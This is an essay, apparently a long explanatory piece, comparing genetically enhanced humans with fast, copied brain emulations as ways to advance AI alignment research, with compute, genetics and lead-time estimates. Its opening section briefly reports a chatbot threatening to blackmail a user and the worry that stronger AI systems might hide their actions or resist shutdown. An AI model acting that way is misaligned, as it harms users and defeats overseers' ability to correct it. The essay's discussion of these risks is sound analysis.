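# Smarter Humans or Faster, Copied Minds: Which Would Do More for AI Alignment?

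## Two ways to strengthen human alignment research

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably do what their makers or humanity intend. Two proposals, neither of them possible yet, would strengthen human research on this problem before anyone builds dangerous AI. Enhancement would raise human intelligence biologically, chiefly by selecting or editing genomes, so that some people are far more intelligent than anyone alive today. Emulation would reproduce the brains of today's best researchers as computer programs that think as they do, then run many copies faster than a living brain.

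Alignment is hard partly because developers train AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system can do things nobody asked for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and expose them. The greater worry is that stronger systems might hide what they are doing or resist shutdown to keep pursuing a goal nobody intended. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the leading companies have no clear method for training models that reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, and they find it increasingly hard to tell a misaligned system from an aligned one by testing.

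AI companies already hand a growing share of their own research to AI systems. The case for investing in people is that they start with human motives. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, groups both proposals under the name "enhanced human labor", meaning much higher-quality work than today's from minds that inherit those motives by default. But he is unsure how reassuring human motives are, since people mostly behave well inside a society that limits what any one of them can get away with, and people with far more power might not. This doubt applies to both enhanced and emulated people, so it does little to decide between them.

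### What enhancement and emulation would involve

The main proposal for enhancement is to change the germline, the DNA that a child inherits. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen described it in 2024 in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. Many genetic variants each have a small association with intelligence test scores. Geneticists add these associations up into a polygenic score, which imperfectly predicts how a person with a given genome will do on the tests. A laboratory would edit cells, or select among chromosomes, until it had a genome with a very high polygenic score, and a baby would then grow from a cell with that genome. Benson-Tilsen thinks the main bottleneck is giving the cell the right epigenomic state, the chemical marks that control which genes are active. Without it the embryo will not develop healthily, and biologists do not yet fully understand how to produce it.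 Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but he expects a much weaker effect because many of the relevant genes act before adulthood.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, explains that emulation requires a scan and a set of rules. The scan records which neurons in one particular brain connect to each other, and how strongly. Current scanning methods destroy the brain by slicing it up. The rules describe how neurons respond to signals and how they change over time. Neuroscientists understand the fast responses, over milliseconds, fairly well, but they know much less about the slow changes, over hours and days, by which a brain learns. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, only a few hundred researchers worldwide work on brain emulation.

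The gap in the slow rules matters a great deal for research. A program with only the fast rules might behave like the person for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories, which would severely limit it as a researcher. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, gave a talk on a quick route to human emulation that prompted a 2023 dialogue, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*. In the comments there, he wrote that emulations from any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn. Only emulations that learn as their originals did are worth comparing with enhanced people. Carlsmith adds a condition about motives. He counts a copy that is too crude to preserve human values as an AI system, not as human labor.

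An emulation that worked would be software, so its operators could copy it with all of its training and knowledge intact, and could run it faster if they had the hardware. An enhanced person has a biological brain that can't be copied or sped up this way, and each one has to grow up and study for years.

### Standard deviations, and what IQ leaves out

People who discuss enhancement measure it in standard deviations (SDs), a unit for how widely a trait varies in a population. On IQ scales the average is 100 and one SD is 15 points, so a person 2 SDs above average has an IQ of 130. If the trait follows a bell curve, each additional SD above average is much rarer than the one before.

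| SDs above average | IQ | Rarity | Expected number among 8 billion people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +2 | 130 | about 1 in 44 | 180 million |
| +3 | 145 | about 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| +4 | 160 | about 1 in 30,000 | 250,000 |
| +6 | 190 | about 1 in a billion | 8 |
| +7 | 205 | about 1 in a trillion | probably none |

Benson-Tilsen's goal is many people at +7 SD. All these figures are relative to the population average, and alignment researchers are already well above it. If a very able researcher today is at +3 or +4, someone at +7 is three or four SDs higher, and this smaller gap is what matters for the comparison.

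The scale ranks people by ability but does not measure how much ability they have. A score of +7 SD indicates how rare a person would be, but not how many more problems she could solve than someone at +4 SD. No existing test could measure that difference, because calibrating it would require many people at +7 SD.

IQ is also only a proxy for research ability. IQ tests use short questions with known answers, whereas alignment research can involve years of work on questions that are not yet clearly defined. Benson-Tilsen calls IQ a "very imperfect" proxy for problem-solving ability, though he thinks it is good enough to use as a guide. The abilities he wants include creativity, wisdom, taste, judgement and skill at philosophical problems. Selecting genomes for predicted test scores would raise these only to the extent that they correlate with the scores.

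### Quality, speed and number

There are three ways to get more intelligence: better thinking, the same thinking done faster, and more minds thinking at once. The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided superintelligence along the same lines. Suppose a mechanic cannot find a fault that comes and goes in a car. The owner could take the car to a better mechanic (quality), the same mechanic could somehow work ten times as fast (speed), or the garage could call in nine more mechanics who are just as good (number).

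The kind of help needed depends on the fault. If someone has to check five hundred connections, ten mechanics can take fifty each and finish about as soon as one mechanic who works ten times as fast. This work is parallel, meaning that people can divide it and proceed at the same time. If each test depends on the result of the last, the work is serial. Nine of the ten mechanics then have nothing to do, while the fast one still finishes in a tenth of the time. If the fault is in the car's software, which nobody at the garage understands, any number of mechanics may keep replacing good parts unless one of them uses the time to learn about software.

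Enhancement mainly makes researchers more capable, while emulation makes them faster and more numerous. We can measure what emulation adds in researcher-years, the total time that researchers of a given ability spend on a problem, counting the time emulations experience rather than calendar time. If *n* copies run at *s* times human speed for *t* calendar years, they supply *n* × *s* × *t* researcher-years. For example, twenty copies at five times human speed would supply 1,000 researcher-years in a decade, as would a hundred copies at normal speed. But each fast copy would have fifty years of continuous thought behind it, compared with ten for each slow copy, which matters if the work is serial.

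### The question

The first group in this comparison is a cohort of enhanced people who are several standard deviations more intelligent than today's researchers, already grown up and trained, and work at ordinary speed. The second group consists of faithful emulations of today's best alignment researchers, which run faster and in many copies but are no smarter than the originals. If either group were available some years before dangerous AI, which would bring us closer to a solution?

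This framing leaves aside which group could exist sooner, and it excludes emulations that engineers have made smarter as well as faster. Benson-Tilsen describes emulation as including such improvements, and one commenter on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* expected success to come from upgrading emulated researchers and doubted that speeding them up would be enough. Upgraded emulations would be smarter, faster and more numerous, so their success would not show which of these advantages had mattered.

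The answer depends on what holds alignment research back. It may be a shortage of researcher-hours, where people of present ability could solve the problem but are too few and have too little time. Or it may be an insight bottleneck, where progress requires ideas that such people rarely or never produce, however long they work. Two other commenters on the moonshot dialogue disagreed about this. One thought a community of unenhanced researchers could likely solve alignment in a hundred years, if a solution exists. The other guessed that the same community would pick a plausible-sounding non-solution and kill everyone at the end of the hundred years. That second guess is partly about the ability to recognise a right answer, which is a different skill from thinking of one.

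The difference between "rarely" and "never" matters. If a good researcher has a one-in-a-hundred chance of finding the needed idea in a whole career, a thousand careers' worth of work would almost certainly produce it. If the chance is one in a million, a thousand careers have about a one-in-a-thousand chance. Both estimates assume that the careers are independent, which is doubtful for a thousand copies of one person.

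Alignment also consists of several problems, which may have different bottlenecks. Running a known test on a hundred models mostly takes time, and twenty copies of a competent researcher would probably get more of it done than one genius. Working out what it would mean for a system much smarter than people to have the right goals may take a new idea. When researchers are waiting for a long experiment to finish, neither smarter humans nor copied minds have much of an advantage. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), also by Benson-Tilsen, argues that nobody knows how to build aligned AI because nobody has the right ideas. When a commenter on his later post *New cause area* suggested that the world has more trouble carrying out existing ideas, he replied that it probably lacks both ideas and execution.

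### Who has proposed each, and the halt they depend on

The best-known advocates of enhancement for this purpose are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that turned to alignment around 2003. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on AI risk, they call enhancement the most promising of several paths worth pursuing once AI development has stopped. Benson-Tilsen has made the most sustained case for the germline route. The moonshot dialogue gives the plainest argument for emulation, which is to run alignment researchers faster instead of making them more productive. Carlsmith lists both enhancement and emulation, and notes that only emulation offers speed and copying. He is mainly interested in getting AI systems to do alignment research safely.

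These people do not fall neatly into two camps. A strategy update from MIRI (2024) reports that Yudkowsky and Soares want smarter humans to work on alignment, and gives uploading (another word for emulation) as an example of how to get them. They see emulation as a way to get better minds as well as faster ones. Dalrymple wrote under the dialogue about his talk that he does not think emulation would save the world, even if it reproduced learning, and that this is part of why he no longer pursues it.

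Yudkowsky and Soares's plan depends on first halting frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems. No such halt is in force. They write in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that enhancement cannot run alongside AI development, because even people well beyond Einstein's level probably could not solve alignment quickly in an arms race. They envision many enhanced researchers with years or decades to work. Benson-Tilsen also gives a pause top priority in *New cause area*, but adds that "in the long run, you still need an out", and he sees enhancement as that way out. A commenter on the same post observed that enhanced children born today would need 20 to 25 years to become working researchers, so a halt that collapsed after ten years would end before any of them could help.

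Emulation depends on a halt for a different reason. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that human emulation will almost certainly arrive after AI that can match people in all areas, and that emulations would then cost far more than AI systems doing the same work. On that view, emulations could matter only under a moratorium long enough for the technology to mature, and the memo calls such a moratorium unlikely.

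## How much smarter, how fast and how many: the engineering estimates

Suppose a halt on frontier AI did last for decades. Several people have estimated how intelligent enhanced people could be, how many emulated minds the world's computers could run, and how fast those minds could run. These estimates are all calculations, because nobody has yet engineered a genome for high intelligence or emulated a mouse brain, let alone a human one.

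### Selecting genomes

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen aims for many people at +7 SD. He thinks that getting safely through the arrival of advanced AI will probably require solving philosophical problems that people alive today could not solve in the few decades available. His target is one SD above +6 SD, the highest level anyone alive today is likely to have reached. He goes no further because changing how humans come into being has many risks, and a larger change would add to them. The target therefore rests on his judgement of how hard the problem is, and no calculation shows that people at +5 SD would fail or that people at +7 SD would succeed.

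His estimate of what geneticists could already aim for is much lower. Existing polygenic scores explain a little over 12% of the variance in IQ. The correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that share, about 0.35, which he rounds down to one third. Raising a genome's score by 1 SD should then raise expected IQ by about a third of an SD. A genome scoring 10 SDs above average would give an expected IQ about 3.3 SDs, or 50 points, above average.

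At the same accuracy, +7 SD would take about 20 SDs of selection on the score (7 ÷ 0.35). A more accurate score would reduce the amount of selection needed:

| Variance in IQ that the score explains | Correlation | Gain from 10 SDs of selection | Selection needed for +7 SD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 0.35 | 3.5 SDs | 20 SDs |
| 25% | 0.50 | 5.0 SDs | 14 SDs |
| 50% | 0.71 | 7.1 SDs | 10 SDs |
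| 70% | 0.84 | 8.4 SDs | 8.4 SDs |

The last row is close to the limit, because Benson-Tilsen attributes a little over 70% of the variation in IQ to genes. So his target depends on larger genetic studies as well as laboratory methods.

One method Benson-Tilsen discusses is iterated meiotic selection. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, shuffles the chromosomes a person got from each parent. A laboratory would put cells through meiosis in a dish, keep those with the highest scores, combine them and repeat. He estimates that this could deliver more than 10 SDs of selection for very roughly $100,000 and a few months of work. But first someone has to find a way to induce meiosis in human cells and keep the resulting cells growing in culture.

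The 50-point gain is only an average. A score that explains about a ninth of the variance leaves the rest to other genes, upbringing and luck, so people with the same high score would differ from one another almost as much as people do now. If the bell curve holds, 10,000 such people would include about 2,400 above +4 SD, while the world already has 250,000. The cohort would add substantially to the world's total only at the extreme. About 23 of its members would be above +6 SD, compared with about eight people worldwide today, and the chance that at least one was above +7 SD would be roughly 40%.

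### Whether the genetic calculation holds

These estimates assume that the polygenic score measures only the effects of genes. Geneticists build such scores by comparing large numbers of mostly unrelated people, which also picks up some effects of upbringing. Parents with high-scoring genomes may give their children more books as well as more favourable variants, but editing a genome changes only the variants. The estimates should therefore use the correlation between score and intelligence among siblings, who share a home but differ in their genes. If that correlation were 0.25, 10 SDs of selection would yield 2.5 SDs, or about 37 IQ points, and reaching +7 SD would take 28 SDs of selection.

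Polygenic scores also add up the effects of variants on the assumption that each variant's effect doesn't depend on the others. Geneticists can test this only on people who exist, nearly all of whom are within 4 SDs of the average score. In a simplified genome with 10,000 relevant sites and two copies of each, where every copy has an even chance of being the favourable version, the average person has 10,000 favourable copies out of 20,000, and one SD is about 71 copies. A genome at +10 SD has about 10,700 favourable copies and one at +20 SD has about 11,400, so a laboratory would not run out of favourable variants. But their effects might stop adding up. If many variants improve the same process in the brain, adding more may do little once some are in place, and an interaction too weak to detect among ordinary people could matter a great deal at +20 SD.

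Raising intelligence could also harm health. Benson-Tilsen discusses Algernon's law, the principle that if evolution could have made human brains smarter by some change and did not, the change probably reduced survival or reproduction. He sees several ways around this. Some of the old drawbacks hardly matter now, such as a brain that needs more food. A laboratory can also remove slightly harmful mutations faster than natural selection does. These are good reasons to expect some gains with little harm, but they do not show how large those gains could be.

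He adds that a laboratory could also select for health and sanity, but this would leave less selection for intelligence. If it divided 10 SDs of selection equally between two unrelated scores, each would rise by about 7 SDs, and the expected gain in intelligence would fall from 3.3 SDs to about 2.4.

Clinics can already do a weak version of genome selection by scoring a couple's IVF embryos and implanting the best one. The gain is small because siblings resemble each other, so the variance of the score among one couple's embryos is about half that in the population. With five embryos, the best should score about 0.8 SD above the couple's average, for an expected gain of about 4 IQ points. Ten embryos would give nearly 6 points, and a hundred only about 9. Real gains are probably smaller, since the score may predict less well between siblings and the chosen embryo may not lead to a birth.

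For editing the brain cells of adults, Benson-Tilsen gives an optimistic ceiling of +2 or +3 SDs. The edits would come too late in life for many of the genes to have an effect, they would not reach every cell, and the editing tools damage DNA. But adult editing has the advantage that it could start with people who are already exceptional. A researcher at +4 SD who gained 2 SDs would keep her training and reach +6, well above the average that 10 SDs of germline selection would give the child of ordinary parents.

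### What one emulated mind would take to run

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates in detail what emulation could supply. Its author, who posts on LessWrong as djbinder, started from models in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025). Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed arithmetic. Anyone can check the multiplication by hand, so the main doubts concern the inputs.

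A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. A computer emulating the brain recalculates the state of all of them every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, or 10,000 times for each second of the emulated person's life. The steps have to be this short because a nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond. Each synapse needs about eight arithmetic operations per step, so the synapses need 170 trillion × 8 × 10,000, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The neurons add about 2% more. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of AI computing, can do about 67 trillion operations of this kind per second. Counting only the arithmetic, one mind would need about 200,000 H100s.

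The bottleneck is fetching data from memory, not arithmetic. Each synapse takes about 16 bytes to describe, which comes to 2.7 petabytes (2.7 million gigabytes) for the whole brain. A chip has to fetch this data at every step of the simulation, and it can calculate much faster than it can fetch, a problem engineers call the memory wall. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the processing speed of hardware has tripled every two years, while the speed of memory has grown only 1.6-fold and that of the links between chips 1.4-fold. djbinder estimates that, because of this bottleneck, a simulation of this kind would need 400,000 to a million chips.

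An event-driven simulation can avoid most of this work. Neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so in more than 99.9% of synapse updates there is no signal to process. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, and calculates all the change since the last signal in one step. In theory this reduces the work on synapses several hundredfold. The memo allows for a 10- to 50-fold gain overall, partly because the few synapses that need updating are scattered across memory, and chips are slow to retrieve scattered data.

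The data still has to be in fast memory when the next signal arrives. An emulation that learns needs more memory, because each synapse must also keep a record of its recent activity. Including those records, djbinder estimates the total at about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one mind would fill about 40,000 chips. The central estimate of 20,000 chips and the optimistic one of 10,000 assume that operators can delete many of the weakest synapses without harming the mind, which nobody has shown. All three figures also assume that neuroscientists have worked out the rules of learning.

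Asimov Press' article on brain emulation also estimates that emulating a human brain would take 20,000 chips, using simpler neurons. The agreement adds little evidence, because Max Schons, who wrote the article, was also one of the two lead authors on the report that djbinder relied on.

### How fast, how many and at what price

The time step also limits speed. All the chips have to finish one step and exchange signals before any can start the next, and a faster mind leaves less time for this:

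| Speed relative to a human | Real time available per step | Distance light travels in that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 30 km |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 6 km |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | 3 km |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | 300 m |
| 1,000 | 0.1 microseconds | 30 m |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 nanoseconds | 3 cm |

With 20,000 chips, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to calculate a step. At five times human speed, this leaves 9 microseconds for communication. At ten times, the calculation alone takes too long. Doubling the number of chips would halve the calculation time and might make ten times human speed possible. At a hundred times, a step would have to finish in about the time a message takes to cross the network and come back, and adding chips would not shorten that time.

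At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, a mind on 20,000 chips costs $40,000 an hour. If it runs at five times human speed, each hour of its thought costs $8,000. The memo compares this with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time, and AI systems would be cheaper still. A faithful emulation would presumably still need sleep, so an hour of actual work would cost more.

The memo relies on a forecast that the world's AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. One percent of that stock could run 20 minds. At five times human speed, they would do 100 researcher-years of work per calendar year, for about $7 billion. A halt on frontier AI might free up many more chips, since companies would no longer need them to train larger models. All the world's AI chips could run about 2,000 minds, which would do about 10,000 researcher-years of work per calendar year.

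A hundred enhanced researchers at ordinary speed would also supply 100 researcher-years per year. At $100,000 per genome, the laboratory work for 10,000 enhanced people would cost about $1 billion, less than running those 20 emulations for two months. The $1 billion excludes the cost of developing the technology and of raising and educating the children, who might not choose to work on alignment when they grew up.

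These speeds are far from anything engineers have achieved. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips. According to Asimov Press, the simulation ran at 1/120 of real time and covered about five minutes of brain activity. It was also much simpler than an emulation. Its neurons had five to ten times fewer synapses than those in a real brain, and the researchers estimated its wiring from a coarse MRI scan. An emulation at five times human speed would have to run 600 times faster than this simulation, with a far more detailed model.

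### Why other estimates are so much higher

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) took 1,000 times human speed as typical for working emulations and thought that costs would stay roughly proportional to speed up to at least a million times human speed. He gives his reasoning in the chapter *Scales*. A neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest electronic circuits switch in about one and a half trillionths of a second. If a program could work out whether a neuron fires in 10,000 of these cycles, the emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another online supplement to their book. They suppose that each firing takes 1,000 transistor operations in a row and conclude that a digital brain could think 10,000 times faster than a person,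 although the brain in their example has fixed wiring and cannot learn.

These arguments concern how fast circuits can switch, whereas the memo's limit comes from moving data and from the size of the machine. Hanson's signal calculation assumes an emulated brain about as big as a real one, so electronic signals travel only a few centimetres. Twenty thousand H100s fill a large building. At a million times human speed, light travels 3 centimetres in the time available for a step, so machines spread over a building could not stay synchronised. They could do somewhat better if distant parts of the brain exchanged signals less often than every step, as the slowness of real nerve fibres might allow. Hanson also assumes hardware built specifically for emulation, and his fastest speeds depend on cheap energy and cooling.

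If human emulation is decades away, the chips on sale in 2026 are a poor guide to what it will run on. A machine that fits in a room and has memory built in among its processors might well reach hundreds of times human speed. Nothing in the memo rules this out. Reaching a million times human speed would require something close to a brain-sized computer that holds petabytes of data without overheating. The estimate of five times human speed is better supported, but it describes existing hardware and could be far too low for the 2040s.

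The disagreement matters less for the total amount of research than it might seem. Hanson points out in a blog post, *Researcher returns diminish*, that a mind running a million times faster costs at least a million times as much. If cost rises in proportion to speed, spending on faster minds buys no more researcher-years than spending the same money on more copies, and the extra speed helps only where the steps must be done in order.

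At low enough speeds, an emulation's cost stops being proportional to its speed. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that a slowed-down emulation needs less computation but still needs memory for everything it knows. Once memory is the main expense, slowing down further saves almost nothing. In that piece, Hanson estimates that this happens at a millionth of human speed or lower. In djbinder's estimate, where the whole mind has to be held in fast memory, memory is already the main expense at human speed, so a mind at five times human speed costs no more per calendar hour than one at human speed, and nobody would choose to run it slower.

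The amount of biological detail an emulation needs is more uncertain than the hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues report that *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gave requirements from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second. Its lowest figure for storage was about 0.6 petabytes. If the lowest figures for both are right, about 8,000 H100s could hold one mind and would have some 500 times the processing power it needs. The network would then be the main limit on speed, and today's chips might run minds at tens of times human speed. At the highest estimate, one mind would need hundreds of millions of times more processing power than all the world's AI chips had in 2026. Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can settle how much detail is enough, probably starting with worms, fish and flies.

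### Making emulations better as well as faster

An emulation may be less capable than the person it came from. Small chemical changes, such as those caused by a course of antidepressants or a few nights without sleep, affect how people learn and feel. The memo infers that slightly wrong learning rules could similarly change an emulation's learning and personality, even if it remained recognisable as the original. An emulation that worked brilliantly for an afternoon but was confused after a month would be of little use for alignment research.

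Operators can improve a workforce of faithful copies by choosing whom to scan. Hanson expects competition to favour copies of about a thousand highly productive people, as exceptional as Olympic gold medallists. Every emulated alignment researcher could then be as good as the best living one, but none would be better.

Training offers a further gain. Operators could make twenty copies of one researcher, have each study a different field for five subjective years, and then make many copies of whichever did best. At five times human speed, this would take one calendar year. The twenty would differ in knowledge and luck but not in native ability. Hanson similarly describes employers who want trainees to vary widely and then copy the most successful.

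Hanson also describes "spurs", copies that start fresh and that operators end or retire when the task is done, usually within a day. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever they learned goes unused. They would suit checking a proof better than a research project in which each month builds on the last. He expects even long-running copies to become inflexible with experience and stop being competitive within a few subjective centuries, which would be decades of calendar time at five times human speed and months at 1,000 times.

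Editing the emulated brain could in principle raise the maximum. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* supposes that a successful emulation could modify itself to become more intelligent. Such experiments are easier in software than in biology. An operator can save a mind, change one thing in a copy, give both versions the same problems and discard the change if it does not help. A geneticist has to wait years to see the effect of an edit and cannot undo it. Hanson is less hopeful because he assumes that brains will remain too poorly understood to allow more than a limited set of useful tweaks.

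An edit that improves problem-solving could also change what the person cares about. Benson-Tilsen considers this risk much higher for emulation than for his other methods, even before anyone attempts improvements. The brain regions beneath the cortex, which have a lot to do with motivation, contain more varied cells and are harder to model than the cortex. Engineers would fill gaps in the model with whatever seemed to work, and the emulation would not go through a childhood among other people that could correct their mistakes. Genetic enhancement at least starts with an ordinary human brain that develops in the usual way.

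Tests would not catch all such changes. Testers can use an afternoon of puzzles to show that an edited copy is faster, but it is much harder to find out whether it will still want to help people after fifty subjective years. Every copy made from the edited version would share any flaw the tests missed. Partial progress is also risky, because a program that reproduced some of the brain's abilities without the whole person could speed up AI development.

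Edited emulations fall outside the comparison between enhanced people and copies of today's best researchers. They would also bring back part of the alignment problem, because someone would have to check that a mind smarter than its makers still had good values.

### Lead times

Neither option could help soon. If biologists solved the epigenomic problem in time for the first enhanced children to be born in 2035, those children would start work as researchers between 2055 and 2060. Schons' optimistic estimate for emulation, in Asimov Press, is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars and with error bars of 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts it a few decades away. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not have any particular researcher's memories or training. A faithful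 copy of one researcher would take longer. Advanced AI could shorten the wait for emulation. In the memo's most optimistic case, emulation would take about six months after AI matches people, and more realistically over a year, since technicians would still have to grow neurons, test the method on mice and prepare human tissue. AI could also speed up the laboratory work for enhancement, but the children would take just as long to grow up. If a halt lasted only ten years, editing adults could therefore help more than the extra SDs from germline selection.

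## Can speed and numbers stand in for better thinking?

The engineering estimates give a rough idea of how many years of thought emulated researchers could supply. They don't cover how many of those years would equal one year of work by someone more intelligent, or whether any number would. The arguments on this point are mostly analogies and thought experiments.

### A fast dog

In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished two ways a mind could surpass ours. A "weakly superhuman" mind thinks as a person does, only faster, while a "strongly superhuman" mind is better in some way beyond speed, which he found hard to describe.

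Vinge thought speed mattered. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. For every week outside, the prisoner would have 19,000 years to plan an escape, and Vinge had little doubt that it would succeed. But he also imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed, and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He clearly expected the answer to be no, and a thousand dogs living for one year each would presumably do no better.

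Elsewhere in the same essay, however, Vinge implied that a large enough gain in speed amounts to a difference in kind. He observed that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, because we can try out possibilities in our heads while natural selection tests a solution by letting animals live or die. He expected a further jump in speed to leave the human past as far behind as we have left the lower animals. But humans gained their speed by acquiring a new ability to model the world, whereas an emulation of a living researcher would gain speed without any new ability.

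### Getting there indirectly

Bostrom divides superintelligence into speed, number and quality, which adds one category to Vinge's two. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a quality superintelligence can do things that humans cannot do in practice, but need not be faster than humans at the things they can do.

Bostrom explains quality by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a mental capability with people who lack it. The second comparison is closer to that between enhanced people and today's researchers, because it stays within one species. For example, someone who cannot tell two melodies apart will not write a good one by trying for longer. But today's best alignment researchers would have the same faculties as enhanced people, only weaker.

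The three forms differ in what Bostrom calls direct reach, the tasks each can do itself. He argues that they have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others and have them do the tasks it can't. Emulated researchers might learn to edit their own brains or perfect the genetics of enhancement, and enhanced researchers might work out how to emulate brains. Either group could then gain all the other's advantages.

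This helps little if time is short. Suppose a halt on AI development lasts ten years. Any of that time the emulations spend creating better minds is time they can't spend on alignment, and the better minds will then need time to work on it themselves. If the emulations choose genetic enhancement, the halt will end before the children grow up, however fast the emulations think. Editing themselves would be quicker, but they would then have to check the values of a mind smarter than their own.

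Indirect reach also requires a mind that can design a better one, which a dog could not do however fast it thought. Bostrom was comparing superintelligences, each far more capable than any existing group of people. A few dozen copies of living researchers would be much weaker.

### The argument that people can understand anything

Some people argue from the theory of computation that a mind can surpass the human one only in speed and memory. In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. It can carry out any calculation that any known computer can, although it may take much longer. Above a fairly low threshold of complexity, every machine can simulate every other. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow Turing's rules too. If thinking is a kind of computation, that person could eventually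 work through every step of a smarter mind's thoughts.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used this argument in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) to reject the idea that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. He agreed that a human who thought ten thousand times faster would be impressive, but said the rest of us could still follow what such a mind did if we played it back in extreme slow motion.

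David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, extends the argument from computing to understanding. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch's answer, from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, appears in an online discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He argues that if our brains lack only speed or memory, computers and paper can supply them, and he quotes Einstein's remark "My pencil and I are more clever than I." If our brains lack something that no such aid could supply, then part of the world is inexplicable, and he thinks believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural. He concludes that people can understand anything that can be understood.

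Deutsch also applies this to differences among people. In the interview *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that more than 20% of American adults cannot do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, brain damage aside, such people differ from physicists only in their "software", meaning what they have learned and want to learn. He compared them to an acquaintance who could learn Mandarin but will never be motivated enough to do it.

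If Deutsch is right, an emulation of any competent researcher already has what it needs to solve alignment, and extra time would let it learn the rest. Patel objected that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some trait that leads both sets of parents to treat them alike. This reply is weak because he could not name the trait, and it would have to affect unrelated families in much the same way. He also accepts that software can be partly genetic. If so, changing a genome could improve the software, and his view weakens the case for enhancement less than it first seems to.

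### Why following the steps is not enough

One objection to the universality argument is that a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* gives the example of the Ackermann function, which grows so quickly that its value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. With an endless notebook and endless time, the commenter could probably compute it for 5 and 5, but would not understand the result any better. Another commenter imagines teaching his kindergarten self the logical operations behind modern electronics. The child could learn to do each one, but he would not know what they were for and could not work out any he forgot.

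The same would be true of emulated researchers who simulated a smarter mind by hand. The simulated mind might understand alignment while the researchers did not, although it could at least tell them what to do. But first they would need a design for that mind, which nobody has. Universality doesn't guarantee that a person could find the right procedure, even though she could follow it. Being able to carry out a computation also doesn't imply being able to understand it. A dog trained to move tokens according to a table of rules could in principle carry out any computation, but that wouldn't show that dogs can understand calculus.

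A defender of Deutsch in the same discussion points out that he does not equate computing with explaining. Deutsch thinks creating explanations takes a further ability, which humans acquired in a single jump. This answers the notebook example, but it means Turing's result no longer shows that people can explain everything. His remaining argument is that anything beyond human understanding would have to be supernatural. But quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees without being supernatural. Deutsch would reply that chimpanzees cannot create explanations at all, and that there is no higher level for us to miss. But he assumes the single jump only tentatively, since he admits that nobody can explain these abilities well.

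The other objection is that extra speed alone can still leave a problem out of reach. Checking every route through 30 cities to find the shortest would take about 10²³ years at one route a second. A mind a million times faster would still need ten million times the age of the universe. Deutsch himself told Patel that solving many problems of this type would take longer than the universe will last. Yet a laptop running a good algorithm can find the shortest route through 30 cities in under a second. Here, one good idea saves far more time than a millionfold increase in speed. However, mathematicians of ordinary human intelligence devised such algorithms, so the example does not show that finding them takes a smarter mind.

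The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports a similar dispute in December 2025 between Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Hassabis described the brain as an approximate Turing machine, and held that such a system can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. LeCun had argued that human intelligence is specialised, and that people are bad at chess because they cannot hold enough possible lines of play in memory. Both can be right, since Hassabis's claim assumes resources that real brains lack. Alignment researchers would have to work within limits, even if emulation loosened some of them.

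Memory may be harder to add from outside the brain than Deutsch's pencil suggests. *Are Human Brains Universal?*, a question posted online, proposes that a mind with a larger working memory could learn abstractions too large to fit in a human brain. A notebook can store all the parts of such an idea, but a reader who takes in only a few at a time may never notice how they fit together. The post predicts that such a mind would do in a reasonable time what would take human scientists centuries, but that the gap would still be smaller than the one between chimpanzees and humans.

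### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

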